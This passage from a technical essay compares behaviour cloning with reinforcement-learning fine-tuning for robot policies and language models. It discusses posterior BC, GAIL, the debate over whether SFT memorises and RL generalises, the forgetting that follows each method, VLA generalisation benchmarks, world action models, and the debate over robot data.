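The posterior gets slight extra regularisation when $HT$ is very large compared with $A$. In a ten-step task with four actions and a modest dataset, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and an unseen action in the first example has a probability of about 1 in 140. If the demonstrator takes that action one time in 20, the pretrained policy needs about seven times as many attempts as the demonstrator to take it. In the state with 1,000 identical choices, the mixture gives the other actions a combined probability of 0.03%, compared with 7.5% for uniform noise of the same weight.

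The theorem shows that the mixture keeps BC's guarantee, an expected loss of at most about $H^2 S \log T / T$ compared with the demonstrator, because it adds most of its randomness where BC might be wrong anyway. With high probability, and ignoring logarithms, the mixture also covers the demonstrator's rarer actions with $\gamma \approx 1/(A+H)$. For common actions, it may need up to $A(A+H)$ times as many samples as the demonstrator. A second theorem shows that no method with the same guarantee can achieve much better coverage than $1/A$, so the mixture is nearly optimal when episodes have no more steps than there are actions. The Atari games discussed earlier rarely meet this condition.

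Robots have continuous actions and seldom visit exactly the same state twice, so counting doesn't work. The practical method has three steps:

1. Train an ensemble of networks to predict the demonstrator's action, each on a different random resample of the demonstrations.
2. Measure how much their predictions disagree in each state.
3. Train a diffusion policy on the demonstrated actions plus random noise, with more noise where the networks disagree more.

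The method needs no rewards during pretraining and still uses only supervised learning. It changes the policy's behaviour but doesn't require the encoder to represent anything the demonstrator ignored, such as the blue block in the grid.

### Fine-tuning results

One RL method in the experiments was Best-of-N sampling. The pretrained policy attempts the task many times, and a value function learns from the successes and failures. At test time, the policy proposes several actions at each step, and the robot takes the one with the highest estimated value. The table gives success rates in simulation before fine-tuning and after 1,000 attempts. The first three tasks come from Robomimic, a benchmark of human demonstrations.

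| Task | BC, before | Posterior BC, before | BC, after | Uniform noise, after | Posterior BC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 71.0% | 69.7% | 59.4% | 61.5% | 74.2% |
| Can | 43.1% | 44.7% | 70.3% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
| Square | 17.9% | 18.1% | 44.8% | 48.1% | 52.4% |
| 16 LIBERO tasks | 22.2% | 23.5% | 33.1% | 43.1% | 55.1% |

Posterior BC performed about as well as BC before fine-tuning and better afterwards in every row. The largest gain was on LIBERO, where one policy had learned all 16 tasks. Fine-tuning made the BC policy worse on Lift, and after 2,000 attempts it had reached 68.1%, still below its starting point. Uniform noise also did better than BC in every row, and it beat posterior BC on Can.

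Posterior BC also helped with RL methods that update the policy's weights or its sampling process. When the DPPO algorithm updated the weights, Posterior BC needed roughly half as many samples as BC to reach 75% success on Square.

Another experiment on Lift, using 2,000 attempts, separated two possible benefits of a wider action distribution. One policy collected the data, and another proposed actions at test time.

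| Policy that collected the data | Policy that proposed actions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| BC | BC | 68.1% |
| BC | Posterior BC | 82.7% |
| Posterior BC | BC | 29.4% |
| Posterior BC | Posterior BC | 81.3% |

The improvement came from having more varied actions to choose from at test time. Better exploration does not explain it, since data from BC was good enough to train the value function. The two effects are hard to separate in methods that keep updating the policy during practice.

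In the real-robot test, Wagenmaker and colleagues cloned ten demonstrations of putting corn in a pot, then fine-tuned with 100 attempts either on that task or on a new one, picking up a banana. On the corn task, fine-tuning raised BC from three successes in 20 attempts to five, and posterior BC from seven to 13. On the banana task, BC rose from two to ten and posterior BC from four to 16. The cloned policy was a useful starting point for a closely related task, and posterior BC's wider action coverage made it more useful. With only 20 attempts per result, the size of the difference is uncertain.

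The same problem occurs in language models. *The Coverage Principle* (2025), which Wagenmaker and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, shows that coverage predicts the success of Best-of-N sampling better than cross-entropy does. They also cite several studies which found that models with a lower cross-entropy loss could perform worse after fine-tuning because they had become overconfident. The standard pretraining loss is therefore an unreliable guide to how well RL will work later.

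### When cloning hurts later imitation

An earlier experiment shows that a cloned policy can be a worse starting point than a random one. Jena, Liu and Sycara (2020), in *Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning*, studied GAIL, an adversarial method that needs expert demonstrations but no task reward. A second network learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's, and the policy earns reward for behaviour that this network classifies as the expert's. The table gives average returns on simulated robots.

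| Task | BC | GAIL from scratch | BC, then GAIL | GAIL with a fading BC term | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,967 | 2,733 | 1,238 | 3,942 | 4,067 |
| HalfCheetah | −389 | 4,547 | 3,808 | 4,558 | 4,501 |
| Hopper | 1,776 | 3,036 | 14 | 3,554 | 3,593 |
| Reacher | −86.7 | −9.8 | −9.8 | −8.0 | −3.9 |
| Walker2d | 789 | 6,718 | 712 | 6,800 | 6,513 |

BC pretraining lowered GAIL's final return on four of the five tasks and made no difference on Reacher. After GAIL training on Hopper, the pretrained policy did no better than a random one, so the adversarial training had erased what it learned from BC.

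Jena and colleagues suspect a general problem with continuing to train a network that has already fitted part of the data. They trained BC on 70% of the demonstrations, keeping the rest for validation, but trained GAIL on all of them. Their experiment doesn't test their suspected explanation. A narrow action distribution could also have limited exploration, or the untrained value estimates could have disrupted the layers shared by the policy and value function.

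Their remedy was to train with both objectives from the start and gradually remove BC:

$$L_t = \alpha_t L_{\text{BC}} + (1-\alpha_t)L_{\text{GAIL}},$$

where $\alpha_t$ halves every ten iterations. This gave the best average return on four tasks and nearly the best on HalfCheetah. The demonstrations were useful early in training, so the problem was not with BC itself but with completing BC before starting GAIL.

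### Does imitation memorise?

Developers of language models also choose between imitation and RL when they adapt a pretrained model. They usually call BC at this stage supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared SFT with RL on a card game and a street-navigation task, each in text and image versions.

In the card game, the model combines four cards into a calculation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 during training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In navigation, the model learned to give compass directions and had to use commands such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. The table gives accuracy under the new rule, per step for navigation and per problem for the card game.

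| Task | Before further training | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

RL improved performance under the new rule, though only slightly in the card game, while SFT made it worse. But RL needed some imitation first, so Chu and colleagues began with SFT to stabilise the format of the model's answers.

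Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced the failure to the prompts. When every training prompt states the same rule, a model can ignore the rule without increasing the imitation loss, just as a robot model can ignore an instruction that the image already reveals. They tested this with *Sokoban*, a box-pushing puzzle. The model learned to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right", and the test prompts renamed these commands. In a "fake" version of the test, the prompt specified numbers but the scoring still accepted only the original words.

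The table gives success rates for a Qwen model. Some demonstrations contained only the next move, while others also contained written reasoning.

| Training | Original puzzles | Numbers as commands | Random symbols | Larger grid, two boxes | Fake test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, moves only | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| SFT, moves only, varied command words | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0 |
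| SFT with reasoning | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| SFT with reasoning, varied command words | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 |
| RL | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0 |

The score of 0.93 on the fake test shows that the first model could still solve the puzzles but did not follow the new commands. Varying the command words almost entirely fixed this, but only written reasoning improved performance on harder puzzles. On a Llama model, combining the two also beat RL, though RL was a weak baseline because it solved only 43% of the original puzzles. RL beat SFT on that model in one difficult card game, by 0.37 to 0.23. Lin and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its average test score, so all these results may be somewhat optimistic.

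### Why reinforcement learning preserves more

A constant prompt does not explain the whole difference, because a fixed rule is equally uninformative for RL. The models already followed unfamiliar instructions fairly well before training, but Lin and colleagues found that this ability declined rapidly during SFT. RL could therefore generalise better by preserving more of this ability.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this idea by comparing how much models forgot after RL and after SFT, at the same level of performance on the new task. They trained a language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and trained the robot model OpenVLA to pick up a can. For each method, they tried many training settings and plotted performance on the new task against performance on older tasks. RL caused little forgetting, while SFT improved performance on the new task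 but worsened it on older ones.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the new policy $\pi$ had moved from the original policy $\pi_0$ on the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x))\big].$$

KL divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A quadratic function of KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image experiment.

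In the image experiment, a network classified handwritten digits as odd or even by outputting a digit, and any digit of the same parity counted as correct. If the network already favoured 4 for an even image, learning to answer 4 required much less change than learning to answer 0. SFT with arbitrary correct labels caused more forgetting than RL, but SFT with the labels that required the least change caused less. SFT on answers from an RL-trained network caused about as much forgetting as RL. The choice of training targets therefore affected forgetting more than whether the loss used imitation or reward.

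RL tends to find solutions close to the starting policy because it samples from the current policy and reinforces the answers that work, which helps it preserve old abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same advantage in an RL method that learned only from correct answers, so penalties for wrong answers were not the cause. Learning from its own samples also means that RL needs action coverage, because it can't reinforce actions the policy never samples. Lin and colleagues' base models rarely earned any reward at first and needed ten steps of SFT before RL could start.

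To keep the model close to the original, Lin and colleagues penalised changes to its weights or output probabilities during SFT on *Sokoban* and the card game. This helped with changed instructions, but it was not enough on its own and helped less than varied prompts did.

### Matching the amount of data

The two methods can also differ in how much data they use. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a Qwen model on mathematics problems and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning task. RL raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. RL generated eight answers per problem, while the usual SFT comparison used one correct answer. Hou and colleagues therefore built SFT datasets that matched different parts of RL's data:

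| What SFT matched | Training examples | General reasoning compared with RL |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | About 15,000 | Worse |
| Problems that RL solved at least once | About 10,000 | Worse, but better than matching all problems |
| Correct answers | About 39,000 | Slightly worse |
| All answers, right or wrong | About 138,000 | About equal |

The largest dataset included about 98,000 wrong answers. Hou and colleagues suggest that these helped because many contained correct intermediate steps. SFT on answers from the RL-trained model generalised better than SFT on answers from a stronger model, and combining the two worked better still. With the largest datasets, SFT on a mix of 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from the stronger one gave a better average than RL.

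Larger datasets also covered more of the rare methods for solving problems. Hou and colleagues used another language model to label the solution methods and found 138. Models trained on more answers used the rarer methods more often in the general tests and solved more questions with them.

Their theorem covers a simplified one-layer model and problems with $K$ valid solution methods. RL learns all the methods about equally, because each correct answer earns the same reward. SFT reliably learns a method that makes up at least $1/\log K$ of the training answers, but it succeeds at most half the time on test problems that need methods with a share below $1/K$. With 100 methods, these thresholds are about 22% and 1%. The theorem assumes that the model already associates each clue in a problem with the right solution, so it doesn't address whether pretraining learned useful features.

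Some of the difference in the main experiment may come from answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, the RL-trained model scored 45.7, while the model trained with SFT on the stronger model's answers scored 1.1. Guessing should score far higher than that, so many answers were probably not in the expected form. On a planning test, by contrast, the model trained with SFT on the RL-trained model's answers scored 58.0, compared with 50.1 for RL.

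Hou and colleagues' best SFT results depended on reward, because an RL-trained model wrote most of the answers. Lin and colleagues likewise took their written reasoning from a model trained with RL on each task, and kept only the correct answers. SFT can therefore match RL when RL has helped produce the data, but these results do not show that ordinary human demonstrations would work as well. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes the generalization gap between RL and SFT in vision-language models to the data, and proposes filtering the data to narrow it.

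### Robot models

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, made a similar comparison with OpenVLA on a task of placing objects in containers. During training, they varied the tables, objects and positions. They then tested three kinds of change:

- **Vision:** new tables, textures and image noise.
- **Semantics:** new objects, containers and instructions.
- **Execution:** new starting positions, and objects that moved during the attempt.

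RL did much better than SFT in execution and moderately better in semantics, but about the same in vision. The execution result fits the usual account of compounding errors, since only RL lets the policy practise recovering from its errors. The similar vision results suggest that RL did not make visual features more robust in general.

Liu and colleagues also found that the RL algorithm PPO, which learns a value function, worked better than GRPO, which compares groups of attempts instead and is popular for language models. Starting from 140 demonstrations halved the practice PPO needed, although PPO reached a similar final level without them.

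The studies controlled for different things:

| Study | What imitation and RL shared | What still differed |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Starting performance and training rule | RL practised with feedback, while SFT learned from fixed answers |
| Lin and colleagues | Base models and types of puzzle | The best SFT data had varied prompts and reasoning from an RL-trained model |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Base model, prompts and level of new-task performance | The source of the answers |
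| Hou and colleagues | Base model, problems and number of answers | SFT used answers from finished models, while RL used its own as it learned |
| Liu and colleagues | Robot model and kind of task | RL could visit new states, while SFT used fixed demonstrations |

For language models, better data can provide much of the benefit of RL. A robot's demonstrations are harder to extend, because the states it needs to learn from depend on its own mistakes. Practice also takes a lot of computing time, even in simulation. Liu and colleagues' main RL runs each took about 42 hours on one high-end GPU. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore combines RL with supervision from recorded data, to keep RL's robustness with less practice.

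## Whether broad demonstration data removes the limit

Defenders of BC pretraining can accept that cloning keeps only action-relevant information but argue that broader data makes more information relevant. An encoder trained on thousands of tasks must keep everything that any of them requires, so a new task is less likely to need information the encoder has discarded. On this view, the failures described so far come from narrow datasets, and the remedy is to train on more tasks, each labelled with its goal so that the actions of demonstrators with opposite aims do not cancel out.

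### A grid with many goals

Suppose the 5-by-5 grid now holds 21 blocks of different colours, which may share cells. In each demonstration, an expert walks to one block and stops there. Stopping is a fifth possible action. The demonstrations cover every target colour except purple. The encoder receives the layout, and the head receives the encoder's output and the target colour.

To clone every expert, the encoder has to keep the right action for each of the 20 targets. That takes at most $20\log_2 5 \approx 46$ bits, while the positions of the robot and all 21 blocks carry about 102 bits. The table shows how the required features change with the goals in the dataset.

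| Demonstrated goals | What the encoder must keep | New goal it supports | New goal it may not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of the 21 blocks | The next action towards each of the 20 | Visit the red block, then the blue one | Walk to the purple block |
| Each of the 25 cells | The robot's own cell | Patrol the edge of the grid | Walk to any block |
| Both kinds | The robot's cell and the next action towards 20 blocks | Visit the red block, then a corner | Walk to the nearest block |

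No expert visited two blocks in a row, but the features contain everything that task needs because it reuses known objects and moves, provided the policy remembers whether it has reached the first block. A million more demonstrations of the other 20 colours would not make the purple block's position relevant to any action. The policy would also fail to find the nearest block, even if every block were familiar, because that task depends on distance and no demonstrated action did.

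Long tasks are harder to cover than short ones. If demonstrators have handled 90 of the 100 kinds of object in a kitchen, a new task with one randomly chosen kind involves only familiar objects 90% of the time. With three kinds the figure is

$$\frac{90\cdot 89\cdot 88}{100\cdot 99\cdot 98} \approx 73\%,$$

and with ten it is about 33%.

Most VLAs require even less of their features, because the network receives the instruction together with the image. Features computed for "walk to the red block" need to encode only the move towards the red block. The weights must be able to extract the information needed to reach any of the 20 blocks, but the loss does not determine what they extract for "walk to the purple block" if the demonstrations don't include that instruction.

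A network may learn more than its loss requires. After learning to match 20 colour words to 20 blocks, it could also match the word for a new colour, such as purple, to the right block, especially if earlier training on captioned images had linked the word to the colour. VLA developers rely on this kind of generalisation.

### Robot models on unseen tasks

*SAFE* (June 2025), a paper on detecting robot failures, reported that most leading VLAs succeeded 30% to 60% of the time on real robots when given unseen instructions without further training. But an unseen instruction can still call for a familiar motion. *Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulations in Cross-task Generalization* (2025) introduced AGNOSTOS, a stricter simulated benchmark with 18 training tasks and 23 new ones. According to *Frame-Level Temporal Alignment for Human-to-Robot Visual Adaptation* (2026), 13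 of the new tasks share some objects or actions with the training tasks, while the other ten have new objects and new actions.

*Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested π0.5, a successor to π0 from the company Physical Intelligence, on tasks divided the same way. The model succeeded on 24.0% of attempts at unseen tasks, averaged over five random seeds. Its successes included closing a microwave and turning off a light, and its failures included closing a laptop lid and turning on an oven. Some of these failures may have little to do with transfer, since even on the training tasks π0.5 never managed to place cups on a holder, though it took meat off a grill every time.

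Other benchmarks alter familiar tasks to test whether a policy has memorised them. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changes the objects, positions, instructions and surroundings in LIBERO. VLAs that scored above 90% on the original tasks mostly failed when objects were moved or the task changed slightly, even when the new task combined familiar parts. In one group of tasks with moved objects, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time, while OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded.

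In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model that accepts images, on LIBERO with RL and no demonstrations. They compared it with earlier papers' results for a π0.5 model cloned from demonstrations of all 40 LIBERO tasks.

| Test | π0.5, cloned | Qwen3.8-27B, trained by RL |
|---|---|---|
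| Original LIBERO tasks | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| Mostly changes to what the cameras see (LIBERO-Plus) | 85.7% | 62.2% |
| Objects in swapped positions | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| A different task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |

When the change only reworded the instruction or restyled the objects, π0.5 still averaged about 96%. Given a new task in a familiar scene, it tended to carry out the old one. This shortcut arises when the scene already predicts the instruction, so the 0.75% mainly measures behaviour, and the features may well have encoded the new target's location. Training a new head on the frozen encoder would show whether they did, but none of these benchmarks includes that test.

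Comparing π0.5 with the RL-trained model does not isolate the effect of cloning, because the two differ in more than their training objective. The RL-trained model has 27 billion parameters and reasons in writing before each move. When Tang and colleagues set it to reason less, its success on the original tasks fell from 74.4% to 21.9%.

The 40 LIBERO tasks are also a narrow basis for judging broad data. Tang and colleagues report that another version of π0.5, trained on the real-robot dataset DROID, succeeded 28.0% of the time on RoboLab-120, a benchmark of 120 simulated tabletop tasks. The benchmarks are too different to attribute the whole improvement over 0.75% to broader data, but the higher score is consistent with the reply. Qwen3.8-27B's success rate on RoboLab-120 rose from 5.4% before any robot training to 37.3% after RL on LIBERO and two tasks from another simulator.

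Progress has been faster on changes in appearance than on changes in motion. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) contains 10,030 altered tasks, and *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists the scores of seven published VLAs on it, which range from 15.6% for OpenVLA to 73.2% for LaST₀, a 2026 model. The three best models all did worst when the robot started in a different pose, scoring 32% to 45%, compared with 76% to 82% when the instructions were reworded. The paper's own method raised the best previous score on altered camera views from 80.2% to 88.4%, but the one on starting poses by only 0.3 points.

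### How action training damages inherited features

A VLA doesn't have to learn what purple looks like from robot demonstrations, because its vision-language model has already learned this from captioned images and text. But cloning can change the features that model learned, and damage them. Losses in depth estimation and object recognition were described earlier. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested VLAs on 50 simulated tasks, also reports that training on actions can erode the original model's general reasoning.

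Two things likely cause the network to lose features. The action loss does not penalise losing a feature that isn't needed to predict any demonstrated action, so updates made for other reasons can overwrite it. A new action head also starts with random weights, so its first gradients carry little useful information about how the rest of the network should change.

Developers have three main remedies. Two of them add terms to the loss:

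$$L = L_{\text{BC}} + \lambda L_{\text{web}} + \beta\, d\big(\phi(o),\phi_0(o)\big).$$

Co-training uses the $\lambda$ term, which keeps training the model on web data such as questions about images. Feature alignment uses the $\beta$ term, which penalises the distance $d$ between the current features and those of the original model $\phi_0$. The third remedy blocks gradients from the action head, so its errors do not change the layers that produce the features it uses.

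*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Physical Intelligence model that combines blocked gradients with co-training. A 4-billion-parameter vision-language model feeds an 860-million-parameter "action expert", which produces continuous movements. Gradients from the action expert do not flow back into the vision-language model, which instead learns to predict the actions in a discrete code, using the cross-entropy loss. The vision-language model also trains on image questions, object localisation, video captions and plain text.

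The vision-language model in π0.7 therefore still learns from demonstrated actions, but through a more stable loss. Blocking every action gradient would leave it without control-specific detail, the same weakness that limited the frozen DINOv2 encoder on LIBERO. Co-training protects only the abilities that the web data covers.

Aligning a policy's features does not guarantee that the policy will use them. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) ties a robot model's action representations to their meaning. This raised π0's average success rate on LIBERO-Pro from 36.0% to 40.5%, but most of the failures remained.

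Extra pretraining designed around the features has produced larger gains with new objects. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), the VLAct model scored 86.6% on a long table-cleaning job, compared with 73.3% for a similar model without the extra pretraining. On long tasks with unfamiliar objects, VLAct scored 82.5% and the other model scored 47.5%. Each task had only ten trials, and replacing the usual object with a toy chicken in a familiar job is a milder test than giving the model a new job.

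RL may avoid much of this forgetting. Tang and colleagues compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after robot training on nine tests of reasoning, coding and vision, and its average score fell by 0.15 points. This agrees with the earlier finding that RL causes less forgetting than imitation.

### Labels that describe how as well as what

Broad datasets mix fast and slow demonstrations, careful and clumsy ones, and different ways of doing the same job. A label such as "clean the kitchen" doesn't capture most of that variation, and Ai and colleagues warn that a model trained naively on such data averages the different behaviours. They use a much longer prompt to address this. Besides the overall task, it can contain the current step, the episode's speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, whether the robot is making a mistake, and images of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

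These labels make failed attempts usable as training data. The network learns to associate poor behaviour with labels that mark it as poor, and at test time the prompt specifies top quality and no mistakes. In one set of comparisons, removing the speed and quality labels made π0.7 worse on every task, and so did removing recordings of earlier robot policies.

Ai and colleagues found that the goal images also made training much faster, because the images turn action prediction into inverse dynamics. They therefore include the images in only a quarter of the examples. At test time, a separate model generates the images from the instruction, which adds knowledge from web images and video that the robot data lacks.

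With this training, π0.7 followed instructions that contradicted its data. In its demonstrations, rubbish always went in the bin and dishes in a tub, and it did much better than π0.5 when asked to do the reverse. It also folded laundry on a type of robot that had never folded laundry in its training data, about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with that robot. A person could talk it through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, one step at a time.

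The air-fryer example closely resembles the red-then-blue task in the grid. A coach breaks a new job into steps, and the policy performs each one with familiar kinds of movement. This is useful, but the plan comes from the coach. Ai and colleagues also acknowledge that their dataset is so broad that they find it hard to say how new a test instruction is. Any test of whether broad data removes the limit has this problem. As the dataset grows, it becomes harder to find a task that is certainly new, and a success could reflect either broader features or a demonstration that nobody remembers collecting.

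### Policies that also predict video

If the trouble is that actions alone make a poor target, a policy can predict something else as well. Researchers call a network that predicts both the future scene and the robot's actions a world action model. With $\ell$ for the instruction and $o'$ for the future observation, its target splits into two parts:

$$p(o', a \mid o, \ell) = p(o' \mid o, \ell)\; p(a \mid o, o', \ell).$$

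The first part is video prediction and the second is inverse dynamics. To predict the next frame of the grid, the network must place the purple block correctly, even if no expert ever walks to it. The network also has the weaknesses of pixel prediction, such as using capacity to model moving backgrounds.

*LaLa-World* (2026) recounts that early systems generated a video of the finished task and then translated it into movements, while later ones predict frames and actions together. *LaLa-World* itself predicts features of the future and skips the visual details.

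*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) presents DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model built on a video generator. In tests on real robots, it generalised to new tasks and environments more than twice as well as leading vision-language-action models. The researchers say that it learned effectively from varied data without many repetitions of each task, and that it adapted to a new robot with 30 minutes of undirected play.

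The advantage does not appear in every test. In the RoboLab-120 results that Tang and colleagues cite, DreamZero succeeded 25.7% of the time and π0.5 28.0%. Both models were trained on DROID, and the benchmark's organisers tested them. NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy reached 36.8%, and an earlier policy in the Cosmos line started from a video model. But GR00T N1.6, also trained on DROID, scored only 7.2%, so the differences between individual models are larger than any clear difference between the two approaches.

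World action models can also lose what they inherit from pretraining, for the same reason as VLAs. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) first trains its video model to follow instructions, then learns actions while preserving the model's ability to predict. The paper recommends that researchers focus more on preserving this ability than on designing the action module.

Even a robot that predicts motion well needs to be given the new task. *Zero-WAM* (2026) uses a video of a person doing the task as the prompt. The network trains on matched human and robot examples, balanced across tasks, so that it can follow a new human video without further training. A video can specify a motion that is hard to describe, but someone has to be able to perform it first.

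### Game-playing models

Games allow a cleaner test of breadth, because a researcher can leave an entire game out of the pretraining data, then train the same network on that game with and without pretraining. *NitroGen* did this with 40,000 hours of play from more than 1,000 games. The large gain on combat tasks came with only 30 hours of data from the new game. Averaged over different amounts of data, pretraining improved task completion by 25% on the 3D action role-playing game and by 10% on a second held-out game, a dungeon crawler seen from above at an angle. These gains are relative, so 25% could mean a rise from 40% to 50%.

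The researchers attribute the difference to the dataset. Action role-playing games make up 34.9% of the hours, while the dungeon crawler's look and mechanics are less common. Two games are too few to confirm this explanation, but it fits the grid, where adding demonstrations helps only with goals related to them. The dataset is also less varied than its number of games suggests, because fifteen games with over 1,000 hours each make up more than a third of the footage.

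*NitroGen* avoids the hidden-goal problem by choosing tasks whose opening screen shows what to do. The model sees a single frame and gets no instructions, and adding earlier frames did not help. The result therefore applies to quick reactions in games with visible goals. Strategy games, where the right move depends on a plan, are rare in the dataset.

*Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance, was trained on more kinds of data, with over 500 billion tokens of computer use, web activity, games, and general text and images. All actions were expressed as keyboard and mouse inputs. It performed nearly as well as first-time human players on 3D web games it had not seen before, and its success rate on open-ended *Minecraft* tasks was about twice that of the previous best model. Unlike the *NitroGen* experiment, these comparisons with people and other models do not isolate the benefit of pretraining. They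 also do not show how much of the performance came from cloning gameplay, because the training data included so much general material.

### Why text prediction gives broad features

Language models are the hardest case for the argument that BC produces only narrow features. They learn to predict what a writer wrote next, using the same cross-entropy loss that trains a BC agent on *Atari*, and their features are useful for a very wide range of tasks.

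One difference is in what the loss covers. The probability of a complete robot recording has two kinds of factor:

$$\log p(o_1,a_1,\dots,o_T,a_T) = \sum_t \log p(o_t \mid \text{past}) + \sum_t \log p(a_t \mid o_t, \text{past}).$$

BC trains only the second sum. It never has to predict an image, and images contain most of the information. In the original grid, a starting layout carries about eight times as much information as the expert's first move. Text has no such division, because each word a writer adds becomes part of what the model reads next. The loss for a document $x_1,\dots,x_T$ is

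$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) = -\log p(x_1,\dots,x_T),$$

which covers the whole document. For text, imitating the demonstrator and predicting the next observation are the same objective, so next-word prediction is BC and self-supervised learning at once.

This doesn't require a language model to retain everything, such as an order number that the document never mentions again. But if the first line of a story places a blue block on a table, a later line may mention the block, and predicting that line well requires the model to have kept track of it. In the robot recording, the blue block can be in view for the whole demonstration without affecting any target action.

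The preceding text also provides much of the information that labels provide for robots. A camera image of a crossroads does not show where the driver is going, but three paragraphs of a rental contract leave little doubt about the kind of document and what the writer is trying to do. In the earlier formula for hidden goals, $P(c \mid o)$ then puts nearly all its weight on one context, so the prediction is close to a single writer's behaviour instead of an average over many. Some context is still hidden. For example, a witness statement doesn't contain the event itself, so a model can only infer what the witness saw.

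The third reason is that text has many authors with different aims, so far more information is relevant to someone's next word than if one person had written everything. Writers also describe things they are not doing. A recording of a cook frying an egg shows one sequence of movements, while a cookbook may explain why the oil has to be hot and what goes wrong if it isn't.

Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at Berkeley and Physical Intelligence, goes further in his essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025). He suggests that language models may copy the results of human learning from text, in "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains", rather than learn about the world as people do. Video models would have to build representations of the physical world without that help. He offers this as the reason video prediction had not matched text prediction by mid-2025.

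If he is right, language models succeeded through imitation, but they learned from an unusual kind of demonstration. Text records many of the concepts that writers use to think, whereas joint movements record only the outcome. This explanation is hard to test directly, and results from world action models suggest that video prediction has since become more useful for control.

### Whether robot data can match text

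Sergey Levine gave reasons for both doubt and hope in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). Text has already been reduced to what people care about, but a camera pointed at a street records pedestrians, clouds and water, and a model could spend unlimited effort predicting any of them. A robot, though, has a job to do, and he regards that purpose as a valuable filter on what it perceives. BC filters in the same way, which helps in cluttered scenes but hurts when the next task needs information that was filtered out.

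He expects variety to solve much of this, because a model that has learned enough behaviours starts to combine them. His example from language is a recipe written in the phonetic alphabet, which dictionaries use for single words but hardly anyone uses for recipes. His example from robotics is a laundry-folding policy that picked up two shirts by accident and put the second one back in the bin, which nobody had deliberately taught it to do. Both examples combine familiar parts in a new way, as when the robot in the grid visits two known blocks in turn, so they don't show that a model can handle an object or movement absent from its training data.

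The amount of data is another obstacle. Levine estimated that Physical Intelligence's robot data was 10 to 100 times smaller than the datasets used for multimodal models, and said that nobody knows how much would be enough. *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) measures the gap between robot data and language-model data in years, and argues that conventional engineering can close it. Levine would rather have robots do useful work early and learn from it, a point he repeated in 2026 on the podcast Automated.

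Researchers disagree more sharply about whether other data can replace robot data. In his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI*, Sergey Levine argues that simulations, videos of people and recordings from hand-held grippers can supplement real robot experience but not replace it. He reasons that a more capable model is better at distinguishing substitute data from real robot data, so less of what it learns from the substitute transfers to the robot. In his view, hiding the difference from the model would prevent this only by making the model weaker.

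Jang (2026), in *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics*, reports a change of mind in the other direction. He once believed that home robots would need millions of hours of remote-controlled operation in customers' homes. He now thinks that a model can acquire general abilities from quite different data and learn to control a particular robot from a small amount of its own. By his estimate, a typical 2026 training collection contains:

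- millions of hours of video filmed from a person's point of view
- hundreds of thousands of hours from hand-held grippers
- tens of thousands of hours from remote-controlled robots
- a few hours of high-quality demonstrations on the specific robot

If Levine's argument holds, the benefit of substitute data should shrink as models get larger and better. If Jang is right, it should stay the same or grow. An experiment could test this by keeping the robot data constant, varying the amount of human video and the size of the model, and evaluating on tasks absent from both sources. Jang instead relies on a series of company and research results from 2023 to 2026, in which many things changed at once. The two camps overlap in practice, as when Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 on human video and web data as well as robot demonstrations.

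Robots may also be able to use the broad knowledge of text models directly. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, camera images and a description of the robot, and had it choose each movement of the arm. It completed 80.6% of LIBERO episodes at its highest reasoning setting and 49.3% at a medium setting. The π0.5 model, which had cloned demonstrations of those same tasks, completed 96.9%. Qwen3.8-27B completed only 1.6% before its robot training, so pretraining on text and images does not by itself produce this ability. Tang and colleagues think that OpenAI's use of RL to train its models to operate computers probably contributed.
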